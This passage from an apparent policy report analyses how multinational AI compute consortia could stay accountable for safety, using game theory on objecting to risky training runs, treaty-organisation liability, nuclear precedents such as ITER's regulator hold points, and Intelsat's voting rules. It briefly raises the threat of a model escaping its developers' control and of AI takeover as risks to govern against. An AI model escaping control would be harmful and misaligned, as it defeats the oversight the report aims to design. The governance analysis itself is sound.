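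A consortium without the United States may be less willing to pause than a developer that is already ahead, if its members joined to catch up. The six other G7 countries had about a fourteenth of the American total of AI compute. Abecassis and colleagues count on five European gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. These would narrow the gap but not put the group ahead. They warn that time is running out and call for rapid action.

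### Restraining power and ensuring safety

Mutual fear works best against dangers that set members against one another. If one government tries to take over the project or use its AI against a partner, the partner has a strong reason to object. Mutual fear helps less against a model that escapes its developers' control, because that threatens every member. They would all want to prevent it, but they might all underestimate the risk, or accept it because they want profits and military advantage.

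In the hypothetical case that opens this report, the five governments have no reason to fear one another over the laboratory's model. The victims are water companies on another continent, and the five governments share the rent from the laboratory. Each government could have full access to the site and a veto over its use, and all five might still approve the run. Greater restraint among members would not have helped the water companies unless at least one government had cared about people outside the group.

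Sharing a facility could, however, directly reduce accidents in one way. Suppose five countries each have a 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous training run to be safe. If each has its own facility and can go ahead alone, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. If they share the only facility and decide by majority, at least three have to make the same mistake, and the chance falls to about 6%. These figures again assume that the countries judge independently, and also that nobody can train the model elsewhere. MAGIC would ban such training, and Forethought's project would restrict it. A bridge-power partnership would do neither, so it would add one more developer that could go ahead by mistake.

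If a project did achieve a monopoly, its members could restrain one another, but outsiders might have little power over the group as a whole. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that a successful global project could become powerful even compared with one of its signatory states. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill called this concentration of power his main worry about a multilateral project. He was confident that a coalition of democracies would be better than a solely American project, but undecided whether it would be better than regulated private companies.

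The supermajority rule for safety policy in his draft treaty would stop the United States from writing the policy alone, but the United States and enough of its partners could still agree on a weak policy and take a serious risk together.

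## The case that more members leave nobody answerable for safety

If the members took a risk together and it went badly, each could point to the others' share in the decision. Sharing responsibility may also weaken safety before anything goes wrong, because a member that sees a problem can leave it to another to object. And if the consortium is a treaty organisation, the law may protect its members from claims by the people it harms.

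### The problem of many hands

Political theorists call the difficulty of assigning blame in such cases the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) coined the term in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* to describe modern governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible.

In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) later explained why the two obvious solutions fail. Punishing only individuals may hurt people who could not have prevented the harm, or let a leader "take responsibility" without facing any consequences. Punishing only the organisation treats everyone in it as equally guilty or equally innocent. Either way, the people whose conduct needs to change have little reason to change it.

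In a consortium, responsibility is divided among governments and companies as well as individuals. In the invented case, each party has a defence, and all the defences may be true. A funder can argue that it paid only a fifth of the cost and that the others would have built the site without it. The host can argue that nobody showed it the test results. The operating company can point to its contract to serve the laboratory, and the laboratory can point to its permission to use the site.

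Thompson judges such excuses by two criteria. A person's act or failure to act must have been a cause of the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. On the usual test, an act is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. If the five governments voted three to two to admit the laboratory, each of the three votes in favour was decisive. If they voted five to nil, no single vote was, since the laboratory would still have been admitted if any one government had voted against it. By this test, the broader the agreement, the harder it is to show that any one member caused the result.

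Thompson rejects that conclusion, because an excuse that applied to one government would apply to all five. He also counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of other acts that were enough to produce the outcome. If any two of the five votes are left out, each of the remaining three is necessary, so all five governments were causes.

He is just as strict about ignorance, which excuses someone only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. A host that never asked for the test results could not use its ignorance of them as an excuse. Officials who claim they were compelled usually had other choices but disliked them. The operating company may have been obliged to accept the laboratory as a customer, but it could still have asked what the model could do.

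Some blame may still remain unassigned. Thompson accepts that the damage from a large disaster can far exceed what the people involved can fairly answer for, even when their faults are added together. But Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think writers have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility is missing in principle when people act together. Even if they are right, a parliament would have to work out who did what from records in five capitals and two companies.

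A jointly built model would have still more contributors than the one in the invented case. Abecassis and colleagues want members to pool researchers and data as well as chips, sometimes including data from their own industries. If a model learned a dangerous ability from one country's data on another country's machines, investigators might struggle even to establish where that ability came from.

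### Waiting for someone else to object

A large membership may also make members slower to prevent harm. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) described a game in which one volunteer is enough to help the whole group, but each person would rather someone else did it.

Suppose all n members of a consortium have seen a worrying test result, and one formal objection would stop the training run. Stopping it is worth b to each member. The objector loses c, because the objection annoys its partners and may turn out to be wrong. Since c is smaller than b, each member would rather object than let the run continue and risk an accident, but would most prefer that another member object.

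Let q be the probability that any one member stays silent. A member that objects gets b − c for certain. A member that stays silent gets b only if at least one of the other n − 1 objects, which has a probability of 1 − qⁿ⁻¹. If all members behave alike and none can gain by changing its behaviour, the two choices must be worth the same:

b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹)

This gives qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n members stay silent is

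qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

The table shows the results when the burden of objecting is a fifth of the benefit (c/b = 0.2). A lone member always objects, since nobody else will.

| Members | Chance that a given member objects | Chance that nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

As membership grows, the chance that nobody speaks up rises towards 20% but never exceeds it. Under the scrutiny formula in the previous section, more members made it likelier that someone would find a flaw. That formula gave each member a fixed chance of finding the flaw, as if checking were its job. In this one, each member acts only if it seems worthwhile, and is more tempted to wait as the group grows. Which formula fits a consortium better depends on whether it assigns the checking or leaves it to volunteers.

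Diekmann's game also has solutions in which one particular member always objects and the rest stay silent. That member knows nobody else will object, so it has no reason to stay silent, and the others have no reason to step in. As long as all the members know which one is to object, the chance that nobody does is zero for a group of any size.

Making it easier to object also helps. If c/b fell from 0.2 to 0.05, the chance that ten members all stayed silent would drop from 17% to just under 4%, about the same as for two members at the original ratio. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* recommends a less obvious remedy, increasing the damage that follows if nobody acts.

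A consortium could use liability to give members a reason to object, but if losses were split equally, each member's share would shrink as more joined. Suppose an accident would cost the members $1 billion in total, and objecting would cost the objector $20 million. With two members, an objection saves each of them $500 million, and the chance that both stay silent is about 0.2%. With ten, it saves each $100 million, and the chance that all stay silent is 17%. With more than fifty, objecting would cost a member more than it saved. Joint and several liability would strengthen the incentive only if a member feared having to pay more than its share.

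### Experiments with groups of different sizes

Diekmann linked his game to the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described in 1968. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) summarises their experiment, in which an assistant faked a seizure in groups of two, three or six people. The more bystanders there were, the less likely the subject was to report the emergency. But each group contained only one real subject, so the experiment could not show how often a whole group would do nothing.

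Later experiments that measured this contradict the formula. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested groups of two to twelve people over 20 rounds. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts, but larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer. Goeree and colleagues explain this by adding some randomness to people's choices in the model. If everyone occasionally volunteers for reasons the original model leaves out, a large group will probably have at least one volunteer.

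Kopányi-Peuker tested much larger groups in an experiment where 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia each made a single decision. One volunteer was enough to earn everyone in the group €10, but volunteering cost either €5 or €8. In groups of three, 31% of people volunteered when it cost €5, and only 67% of groups had a volunteer. When it cost €8, those figures were 20% and 41%. In groups of about 100, around a fifth of people volunteered, although the model predicts less than 1%. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, but there were only 16 such groups, and just four had more than 15 people.

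These results show that each member may contribute less as a group grows, and that even very small groups often fail. They give little support to the idea that larger groups are more often silent. Forethought's project would have nine founding members, closer to Kopányi-Peuker's groups of three than to her groups of 100.

Members may also wait too long to act. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but roughly two-thirds of those did so only at the last moment. A consortium might not know when its last chance to act was, since the developer could copy a finished model and take it elsewhere.

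Governments differ from these volunteers in ways that could strengthen or weaken the result. The people in Kopányi-Peuker's experiment knew that somebody had to act and exactly what it would cost. A ministry would first have to work out whether a test result was alarming, and then accuse a partner whose support it might need later. But ministries can talk to one another and agree on who will object, which her subjects could not do.

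### What the law expects of members

A member that expects to pay nothing after an accident has less reason to object beforehand. Members of a treaty organisation may expect this, because the organisation usually has immunity and is a separate legal entity from its members.

In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights held that states cannot escape their human rights obligations by creating an organisation and granting it immunity. But it found that Germany had not denied the claimants, who had brought employment claims against the European Space Agency, their right to a court. It again found no breach in a 2009 case about NATO's procedure for staff disputes. The people in both cases had worked for the organisations. A water company on another continent would need a claims procedure open to outsiders, which the founders would have to create.

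If the organisation runs out of money, the next question is whether its members must pay. The House of Lords addressed this in a well-known 1989 ruling, *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia*. The International Tin Council, whose members were 23 states and the European Economic Community, tried to steady the price of tin using a stock of metal and cash. When prices fell, the Council collapsed, owing millions of pounds to banks and metal brokers, who sued the members.

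The creditors lost. Lord Templeman, one of the judges, reasoned that the Council was a legal person distinct from its members, who had not been parties to its contracts. The creditors also claimed that international law made member states jointly and severally liable unless their treaty clearly ruled this out. He found no plausible evidence of such a rule, and added that British courts could not have enforced it anyway.

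Lord Templeman also considered what would have happened if the creditors had won. In practice they would all have claimed the full amount from Britain, the host state, because that was the only remedy a British court could enforce. Britain would then have had to recover the money from the other members. Some might have offered an equal share, some only the 1% they had agreed to contribute to the Council's capital, and some nothing. This passage is relevant to any country asked to host a shared data centre.

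The ruling was about debts under contracts. A bank can find out who is liable for a borrower's debts before it lends, whereas the water companies never chose to deal with the consortium. A court might be more sympathetic to them, but the members' separate legal status would still be an obstacle to their claims.

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011) do not hold a state responsible for an organisation's wrongful act merely because it is a member. A member is responsible if it accepted responsibility towards the injured party or led that party to rely on its responsibility. Even then, its responsibility is presumed only to supplement the organisation's.

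A state can also be responsible if it knowingly helps or directs the organisation to do something that would be wrongful for the state itself, if it coerces the organisation, or if it uses the organisation to get around its own obligations. But an act that follows the organisation's rules, such as casting a vote, does not in itself count as helping or directing. In Forethought's project, the United States could pass an ordinary decision with its own votes alone and argue that it had only voted.

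It is unclear whether that argument would succeed. The International Law Commission expects the number of members and the nature of a state's involvement to decide borderline cases. A small membership is also one suggested reason an outsider might reasonably rely on the members to pay, though it is never sufficient on its own. Three states that ran a data centre together would therefore be somewhat more exposed to liability than thirty, so the argument about numbers has some basis in law.

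The articles leave large gaps. They apply only to breaches of international obligations, and a consortium that rented chips to a laboratory might not have breached any unless it had a duty to take precautions. They do not cover companies that join as members. The Commission also warns that some of the articles rest on limited practice and may carry less authority than its corresponding rules for states.

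### What supporters of joint projects concede

Some supporters of multinational AI projects accept part of the case against a large membership. Tan and colleagues warn of coordination problems, and in the Forethought proposal, MacAskill warns of leaks. He also concedes that an international project would be more bureaucratic than a purely American one. As a result, it could fall behind its competitors or make incompetent decisions that end in catastrophe, including a takeover by AI.

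MacAskill would give the United States a majority of the votes on ordinary questions, partly so that decisions can be made quickly. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding members. His design therefore gives up some of the mutual restraint he values in exchange for speed, although outsiders would at least know which government had made most of the decisions.

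Delay would matter most in an emergency. If a shutdown needs every member's consent, and each government independently has a 90% chance of replying within a day, the chance that all do so is 81% with two members, 59% with five and 35% with ten. An operator with the power to stop first and consult afterwards would not have to wait for these replies.

Tight security can weaken accountability by giving members an excuse. Governments that are not allowed to see the test results can plead ignorance with some justification. By Thompson's standard, that excuse would fail if a government had accepted the arrangement so that it could deny knowledge later.

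### Precise duties

In many of these examples, the trouble comes more from unclear duties than from the number of members. Thompson's own remedy for the problem of many hands is to add more people, "but with more precisely defined responsibilities". He would appoint overseers to watch how an organisation works and make or recommend changes. If they neglected this task, the public would know whom to blame, even for an accident with many causes.

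The overseers would need both independence and inside knowledge. These are hard to combine because people often learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it. Thompson also wants to separate conflicting tasks, a lesson he draws from the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In a consortium, the host's finance ministry should therefore not be able to direct the inspectors of a site it has invested in.

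Clear duties would help with the other problems too. Once one member has the job of objecting, the others have no reason to wait for a volunteer. The founders can accept liability in their treaty, though the International Law Commission notes that if they only promise one another to provide funds, an injured outsider may have no claim. On this view, a consortium of twenty with well-defined duties could be more accountable than a partnership of two that had never decided who would check the model.

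The number of members still matters, because they have to agree on the duties. Each government would be signing a text that might one day be used to blame it, and twenty governments are more likely than two to settle on vague wording.

The same pressure can affect an inquiry after a disaster. Thompson describes how the American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, with ten members from both main parties, chose not to blame individuals. One of its two chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have split the commission. The commission did recommend a national intelligence director with personal responsibility for coordination, but the new director never received the necessary authority over budgets and staff.

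The commission on the financial crisis that began in 2007 tried to identify those responsible, but split along party lines. The majority listed so many culprits that some dissenters complained that nothing stood out. An inquiry with a delegate from every member of a consortium would face similar pressures, since each delegate would have a government to protect. Founders who wanted a frank inquiry would need to choose independent investigators and agree on their powers before any member had something to hide.

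## The case for one responsible operator under an outside inspector

Founders could apply the same idea before any accident by giving an independent body the power to inspect the work and stop it. On this third view, a consortium can share its funding, benefits and strategic votes as widely as it likes, but one named operator must hold the safety duties and answer to an inspector that the members cannot outvote. The number of members then matters little, because an operator with thirty owners faces the same inspector and rules as an operator with two.

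In Bovens's terms, the operator is the actor and the inspector is the forum. Objecting is the inspector's job, so oversight doesn't depend on someone volunteering to object. Nuclear law has long worked roughly this way in deciding who pays for an accident and who may stop the work.

### One party pays

Two treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, set the main international rules on paying for nuclear accidents. Both make the operator of a nuclear installation liable for the damage, whoever was at fault. Lawyers call this channelling. If a faulty valve causes a leak, the victims claim from the operator and cannot sue the company that made the valve. They have to show that the leak harmed them, but they need not prove that anyone was careless. The operator can recover the money from the valve maker only if their contract expressly allows it. (It can also pursue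 an individual who meant to cause the damage.)

The operator must carry insurance or some other financial guarantee. In return, its country may cap its liability. Under a revision of the Paris Convention that took effect in 2022, the cap for an ordinary installation must be at least €700 million. If the insurance falls short of the required amount, the state must make up the difference. The courts of a single country, usually the one where the accident happened, hear all the claims.

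Victims know whom to sue and may be paid quickly. Suppliers also benefit, because they don't each have to insure against the same disaster. Japan belongs to neither treaty, but its law also channels liability to the operator, without a cap. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Tokyo Electric Power paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, largely with money the state advanced. A lawsuit against the reactor makers General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi failed.

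Channelling liability to the operator gives everyone else less reason to be careful. Suppose a supplier could spend $10 million on a safer part that would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident by two percentage points. The expected saving is $20 million, so the part is worth buying. A supplier that cannot be sued has no reason to pay for it, but an operator liable for the whole loss would. If the law caps the operator's liability at $300 million, however, its own expected saving is only $6 million, and neither buys the part. Channelling therefore needs either a high cap or an inspector who can require the part.

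It is harder to decide which operator should bear liability in AI than in nuclear power. The company that runs a nuclear plant also controls the hazard. In the invented case, the operating company runs the chips, but only the laboratory has tested the model. If liability were channelled to the operating company, the water companies could easily find the defendant, but it would have known nothing about the model. The laboratory has that knowledge but may have little money to pay damages. Making the laboratory liable looks better if it must prove it is insured before renting any chips.

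Even then, the water companies would have to prove that the criminals used this model. They would also need a treaty that covers victims in their own country, and insurers willing to price a risk with almost no history of claims.

### Seven members and one regulator

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France, is meant to show that fusion can be a large-scale source of energy. China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States created the ITER Organization by a treaty signed in 2006. The EU bears 45.6% of the construction cost and the other six bear 9.1% each, according to the annual safety report that French law requires ITER to publish (ITER, 2026). The members contribute mostly parts rather than money. Each has an agency that orders components from its own industry, and the ITER Organization assembles them.

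An arrangement like this could easily suffer from the problem of many hands. But Article 14 of the treaty requires the Organization to observe French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing. The French government and the nuclear regulator (ASNR, known as ASN before a 2025 merger) treat the Organization as the operator, and it is responsible for the design, manufacture and construction of the whole machine, including parts that it did not order.

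France authorised the construction of ITER in 2012. ASN then set several "hold points", stages that the operator may not pass without the regulator's approval. The one that later caused trouble barred ITER from welding together the first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber in which fusion will take place. *The next step in ITER licensing* (Perrier, 2022) explains that ASN set this hold point because ITER could not undo the weld. Perrier, who headed ITER's safety department, described such hold points as a normal part of nuclear regulation.

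ITER asked for permission in February 2021, and ASN had a year to decide. On 25 January 2022, a week before the deadline, ASN (2022) refused. Some of its reasons concerned radiation. ITER planned to produce more neutrons over the machine's life than the design allowed for, and its radiation maps did not show that workers would be safe. In particular, the maps did not properly account for how materials become radioactive under heavy neutron bombardment. ITER had also not finished designing the shielding.

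Heavier shielding would add to the load on the concrete slab under the reactor. ASN had let ITER pour that slab in 2014 on condition that it later prove the slab could carry the finished machine. ITER's model of the building left out recent design changes, certain extreme earthquakes and some known defects, such as places where the slab had come away from its earthquake supports. Finally, the first two vessel sections were slightly the wrong shape, so the planned welding method might not work. Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn't clear* attributed this to damage on the journey from South Korea, whereas ITER's safety report attributes it to distortion from welding during manufacture.

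ASN told ITER not to do anything with the misshapen sections that would be hard to reverse, and suggested a thorough design review with outside experts. A month later, Perrier wrote that the refusal had not yet affected the schedule, because the second section would not be ready for months. ITER read the hold point as covering only the welding, and in May 2022 it lowered the first section, with its magnets and thermal shield, into the reactor pit.

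Then, according to ITER's *The year that was*, engineers found cracks in the cooling pipes of thermal shield panels like those already in the pit. ITER had to take the whole module out again. ASN's letter had not mentioned the thermal shields. The inspector had caught several serious problems that the operator was ready to build over, but it missed the cracks, which ITER found through its own checks.

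### Delay and redesign

ITER first planned to start up in 2018, then in 2025. A new plan in June 2024 put the first research operations in 2035. The regulator was not to blame for the whole ten-year delay, since the cracked pipes and misshapen sections needed repair whatever ASN decided, and the pandemic had already slowed the work. But ASN's refusal did prevent ITER from welding before the shielding dispute was settled.

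The new plan changed the machine as well as the dates. Tungsten replaced beryllium, which is toxic, as the vessel's lining. According to slides Becoulet presented for ITER in February 2025, the assembly team would weld all nine sections at once instead of in groups of three.

ITER also proposed to make its safety case in stages, after finding it difficult to make a convincing one for the project's entire life at once. The first experiments would use only hydrogen and deuterium. The next would add tritium, which is radioactive, but keep total neutron exposure to about a hundredth of the lifetime figure. Measurements from that stage would support the safety case for full operation.

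By the end of July 2026, six of the nine modules were in the pit, and ITER expected to install the last in mid-2027 (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026). World Nuclear News reported on 5 October that the final vessel section had since arrived from Italy (*Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). The hold point was still in force at the end of 2025, nearly four years after the refusal. ASNR wrote in its report on that year that ITER planned to apply again in 2026.

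ITER's operator and its inspector describe the same period rather differently. In *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development*, ITER's director-general counts renewed trust with the regulator among the project's achievements (Barabaschi, 2025). The regulator, ASNR, found after five inspections in 2025 that ITER had not finished reorganising its safety work and was paying too little attention to the effects of its many design changes. Without an outside inspector, ITER's members would have had to rely mainly on the operator's account.

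None of the seven members had a vote on the hold point, so the United States, China and Russia did not have to agree about the concrete slab. This is good evidence that a large and politically divided membership can accept a single safety authority.

ITER is a weaker model for compensation. Under its treaty, membership does not make a state liable for what the ITER Organization does. If a loss exceeded the available budget and insurance, the members could raise more money only by unanimous agreement.

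CERN has a looser arrangement, in which the operator writes more of the rules. Its site straddles the French-Swiss border, and applying a different country's law to each part of an accelerator would be awkward. Under an agreement of November 2010, CERN keeps its own safety rules, while the French and Swiss authorities jointly check its work on radiation protection and safety. A consortium with data centres in two countries might find this easier to negotiate than ITER's model, though it would give up some of the inspector's independence.

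### An inspector for AI

Belfield similarly separates the two roles by keeping his International AI Agency outside the partnership that develops the AI. He contrasts it with another proposed body, which would certify whole countries and leave them to supervise their own companies. Belfield's agency would look at individual firms and data centres. It would begin by using published documents to compare what companies had promised with what they did, then test cryptographic methods of remote monitoring, and eventually send its own auditors into data centres.

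Keeping the inspector separate from the developer removes a conflict of interest, since an inspector that shared in a model's profits would have a reason to approve it. Congress split up the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The agency Belfield proposes would have some of the same conflict, because it would also promote AI research and share the benefits.

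He takes this dual mandate from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is an imperfect model for stopping dangerous work. Its inspectors mainly check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. National regulators decide whether a reactor is safe to run, and the agency cannot order a shutdown. If it finds a violation of its safeguards, it can report the country to the United Nations Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. An "IAEA for AI" would therefore need its own power to stop dangerous work, or a national regulator beside it that could do what ASN did.

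Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty requiring anyone who trains a model above a set amount of compute to accept audits of the model, its security and the developer's management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee these audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

### Does ITER resemble an AI project?

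ASN could compare ITER's radiation maps with legal limits on exposure, but AI has no agreed unit for measuring danger. Scholefield and colleagues describe model testing as an immature science, in which small changes to a test's wording can alter the result. They cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which has warned that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because ITER's standards were not fully settled either. Its vessel was originally covered by pressure equipment rules suited to fission reactors, where pressure is the main load, but electromagnetic forces matter more in a fusion machine. On 14 April 2026, ASNR exempted the vessel from those rules but kept it under nuclear safety supervision (ITER, 2026). An inspector can apparently work with standards that are still changing, provided it can tell a good safety argument from a bad one.

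That makes the burden of proof important. ASN only had to find that ITER had not shown the machine to be safe, not that the machine was dangerous. Some of the AI proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would likewise require developers to give evidence of safety. With today's tests, an inspector might never approve anything if it took this rule literally, or never stop anything if it had to prove danger.

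ITER's staged approach is a possible solution. A developer could train a smaller model under tight limits and use the results to argue for a larger one. This would work less well if the larger model gained abilities that the smaller one gave no sign of. Belfield notes that developers often learn what a system can do only after training it.

Speed is a bigger problem. ASN had a year to consider one application, while the laboratory in the invented case rented its chips for only three months. Waiting is also expensive. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster of 2028 will cost $20.6 billion. Spread over five years, that is about $340 million for each month the chips stand idle, excluding power and staff. An inspector would come under heavy pressure to hurry, and might need evaluators inside the laboratory to conduct its review during training.

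The inspector could also copy ASN's choice of hold point. ASN let ITER make and move parts, but not weld them. For a model, the closest equivalent to welding is the moment its weights leave the secure site. A review at that point would delay the release without leaving the chips idle, because the operator could rent them to someone else. But the review would come too late for a model that was dangerous to train or to use inside the laboratory, so the riskiest runs would also need an earlier hold point.

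National jurisdiction matters for the same reason. ITER's reactor cannot leave France, where French law applies to everything on the site, but a laboratory can move a model to another country within hours. The host country's inspector would have power over the data centre but perhaps none over a foreign laboratory that had taken its model home. The operator could narrow this gap by making inspection a condition of rental for every customer. Other regulators, such as the European Commission, may also have powers over the model where the laboratory sells it.

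### When the host is also the dominant member

France hosts ITER and is one of the countries contributing to the EU's share, so it had good reason to want the project to succeed. Its nuclear regulator, ASN, still refused permission. ASN could refuse because French law made it an independent authority in 2006, with commissioners who take no instructions from ministers.

In Forethought's project, the United States would be the main host and hold a majority of the votes. An American regulator would have to stop a project in which its own government made most of the decisions, possibly one that the president considered vital to national security. Even a regulator with strong legal protection might hesitate, and if it did act, Congress or the president could try to weaken it. The smaller members would have accepted a single safety authority believing it was outside the consortium, when in practice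 their largest partner had influence over it.

An international inspector would be harder for the host to dismiss, but it would need the host's permission to enter. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers allow the IAEA to inspect only the civilian facilities they choose to offer. A dominant host could likewise limit inspections to the data centres it chose.

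The other members could ask for some protection in the treaty, such as a clause that automatically stops their payments and chip deliveries if the host overrules the inspector. The host would then lose a lot by overruling the inspector, particularly if the members included the countries that make the chips, but it could still finish the run on the machines it already had.

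## Does a seat give a member control? Voting weights and vetoes

Members that cannot rely on an independent inspector have to protect themselves with their votes. Founders tend to bargain hard over how many votes each member gets, but a member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its power. A country with 49% of the votes may have no more power than one with 1%, and under a slightly different split both might have none.

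### Decisive votes

Suppose three countries, A, B and C, own a data centre. A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs more than half of the 100 votes to pass. It passes if A and B, A and C, or all three vote for it. B and C can't pass it without A because they have exactly 50 votes between them.

A member of a winning group is decisive if the proposal would fail without its vote. A is decisive in all three winning groups, B only in the group of A and B, and C only in the group of A and C. The Banzhaf index measures power as each member's share of these five decisive positions, which gives A 60% and B and C 20% each, even though B has 49 times as many votes as C.

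If A then gains two votes from B, it has 52 and can pass anything alone. Its index rises to 100%, while B and C become what voting theorists call dummies, members with votes but no power. Dummies can also exist when no member has a majority. Lumen Learning's *Weighted Voting* gives an example in which five members have 7, 6, 3, 3 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs 16. The member with 2 votes is never decisive.

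The lawyer John Banzhaf defined the index in a 1965 article, which Macmillan's *Suggested Readings* describes as showing that weighted voting on a county board in New York was unfair. The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely. Governments don't vote that way, because allies vote together and some depend on others for their defence. The index therefore measures the effect of the voting rules without accounting for politics. That still helps founders, who have to write the rules before they know what the members will disagree about.

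A single index also hides the difference between a member's power to prevent action and its power to initiate it, which matters for safety. The sociologist James Coleman measured these separately and added a third measure, the power of the whole body to act. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) applied all three to the International Monetary Fund and the EU's Council of Ministers.

In the 50–49–1 example, A can prevent every decision, because nothing passes without it. Its power to initiate is lower, at 60%. Five of the eight possible combinations of votes in favour fail (nobody, A alone, B alone, C alone, and B with C), and adding A's vote would make three of those five pass. C can prevent a third of the decisions that would otherwise pass and initiate a fifth of those that would otherwise fail.

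### Higher thresholds

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated the choice of a voting threshold as a trade-off. With a low threshold, a member may be harmed by decisions it opposed. With a high one, members bargain for longer, and any member whose vote the others need can demand something in return. The best threshold minimizes the combined losses from harmful decisions and bargaining, so it should be higher for decisions that could do a member great harm.

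Nine members with equal votes can split for and against a proposal in 512 ways. If the proposal needs five votes, half of these splits pass it. If it needs six, about a quarter do, and if it needs all nine, only one does. The proportion of splits that pass a proposal is Coleman's measure of a body's power to act.

Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, found that the original rules of the United Nations Security Council left it almost unable to act, and that enlargement reduced its power to act further. The Council began with eleven members, and a resolution needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. If abstentions are left out, 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of yes and no votes pass a resolution, or 2.8%. After the Council grew to fifteen members and the threshold rose to nine votes, the share fell to 2.6%.

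A deadlocked governing body is safe only if nothing dangerous happens during the deadlock. That may be true before a training run begins, but not once the run is under way.

### How Intelsat divided its votes

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled his project, began with an interim agreement in 1964. The United States wanted a quick success in its space race with the Soviet Union. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States won favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them later. The agreement allocated votes by each country's expected use of the satellites, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic.

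The annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. (Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, which looks like a mistake, since Doyle's *International Satellite Communications and the Law* also gives 61%.) A country needed 1.5% for a seat of its own on the governing committee. Ten of the 19 countries in the annex had less and could get a representative only by joining a group.

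A private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), held the American votes. Congress had authorised it in 1962, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Comsat had the largest vote and also managed the satellite system.

Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, which Comsat could supply alone. On fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches and Comsat's own fee, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 percentage points. Comsat was the largest member with 61%, so the threshold was 73.5%. The other members held only 39% between them and could not approve any of these matters without Comsat, but Comsat also needed at least 12.5% from other members.

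Comsat could not get the 12.5 points it needed from countries outside Europe. Canada had 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2%, a total of 8.5%, and every other country in the annex was European. Britain, France or West Germany could supply the remaining four points alone, and Italy and Switzerland could supply them together.

If the committee had not reached a decision after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points for choosing the satellites for the first global system, and for the budgets, contracts and launches needed to build it. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so a united Europe could delay these decisions for two months but not block them permanently. The match was probably deliberate, because the United States had insisted on bringing the three countries into the talks as a counterweight to Europe.

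Europe's position also weakened as membership grew. New members could hold up to 17% of the votes, and the original members' shares shrank in proportion. The American share could fall to about 50.6% by this arithmetic, or 50.5% according to Forethought, so the United States would always keep its majority. Once newcomers held about 4.4%, their votes and those of Canada, Australia and Japan would total 12.5%, enough for Comsat to pass even the fourteen listed matters without European votes.

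The members seldom had to count votes in this way. The treaty required the committee to seek unanimity, and Forethought reports that most decisions were unanimous. It is unclear whether Comsat compromised to keep its partners happy or the partners saw no point in opposing a company that could outvote them.

Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, recalled in an interview for COMSAT History that Intelsat was for six years "very much a creature of the United States". Comsat also drafted the budgets and recommended which satellites to build, so the committee usually voted on Comsat's proposals. The Banzhaf index does not account for who writes the proposals. In an AI consortium, a developer that wrote both the training plan and the safety report would have a similar advantage over the governments voting on them.

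### A limit on the largest member

The promised renegotiation began in 1969. In *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an internal paper from November 1968, US government officials had considered what they could accept losing. They had proposed requiring a two-thirds majority for important decisions, which would have let the United States keep blocking them. European governments wanted a rule under which the largest member could neither block nor impose a decision, even with the support of one or two other large members.

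The officials concluded that they could not keep the veto. They preferred to give it up directly, through a rule requiring at least three members to block a decision, and to keep as many votes as possible for passing their own proposals. They expected to lose little, because they believed they could almost always find two other members unwilling to overrule the United States on something important.

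The final treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), took effect in 1973. It capped each governor at 40% of the votes, however much the member they represented used the satellites, and shared any excess equally among the other governors. An important decision needed the approval of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes.

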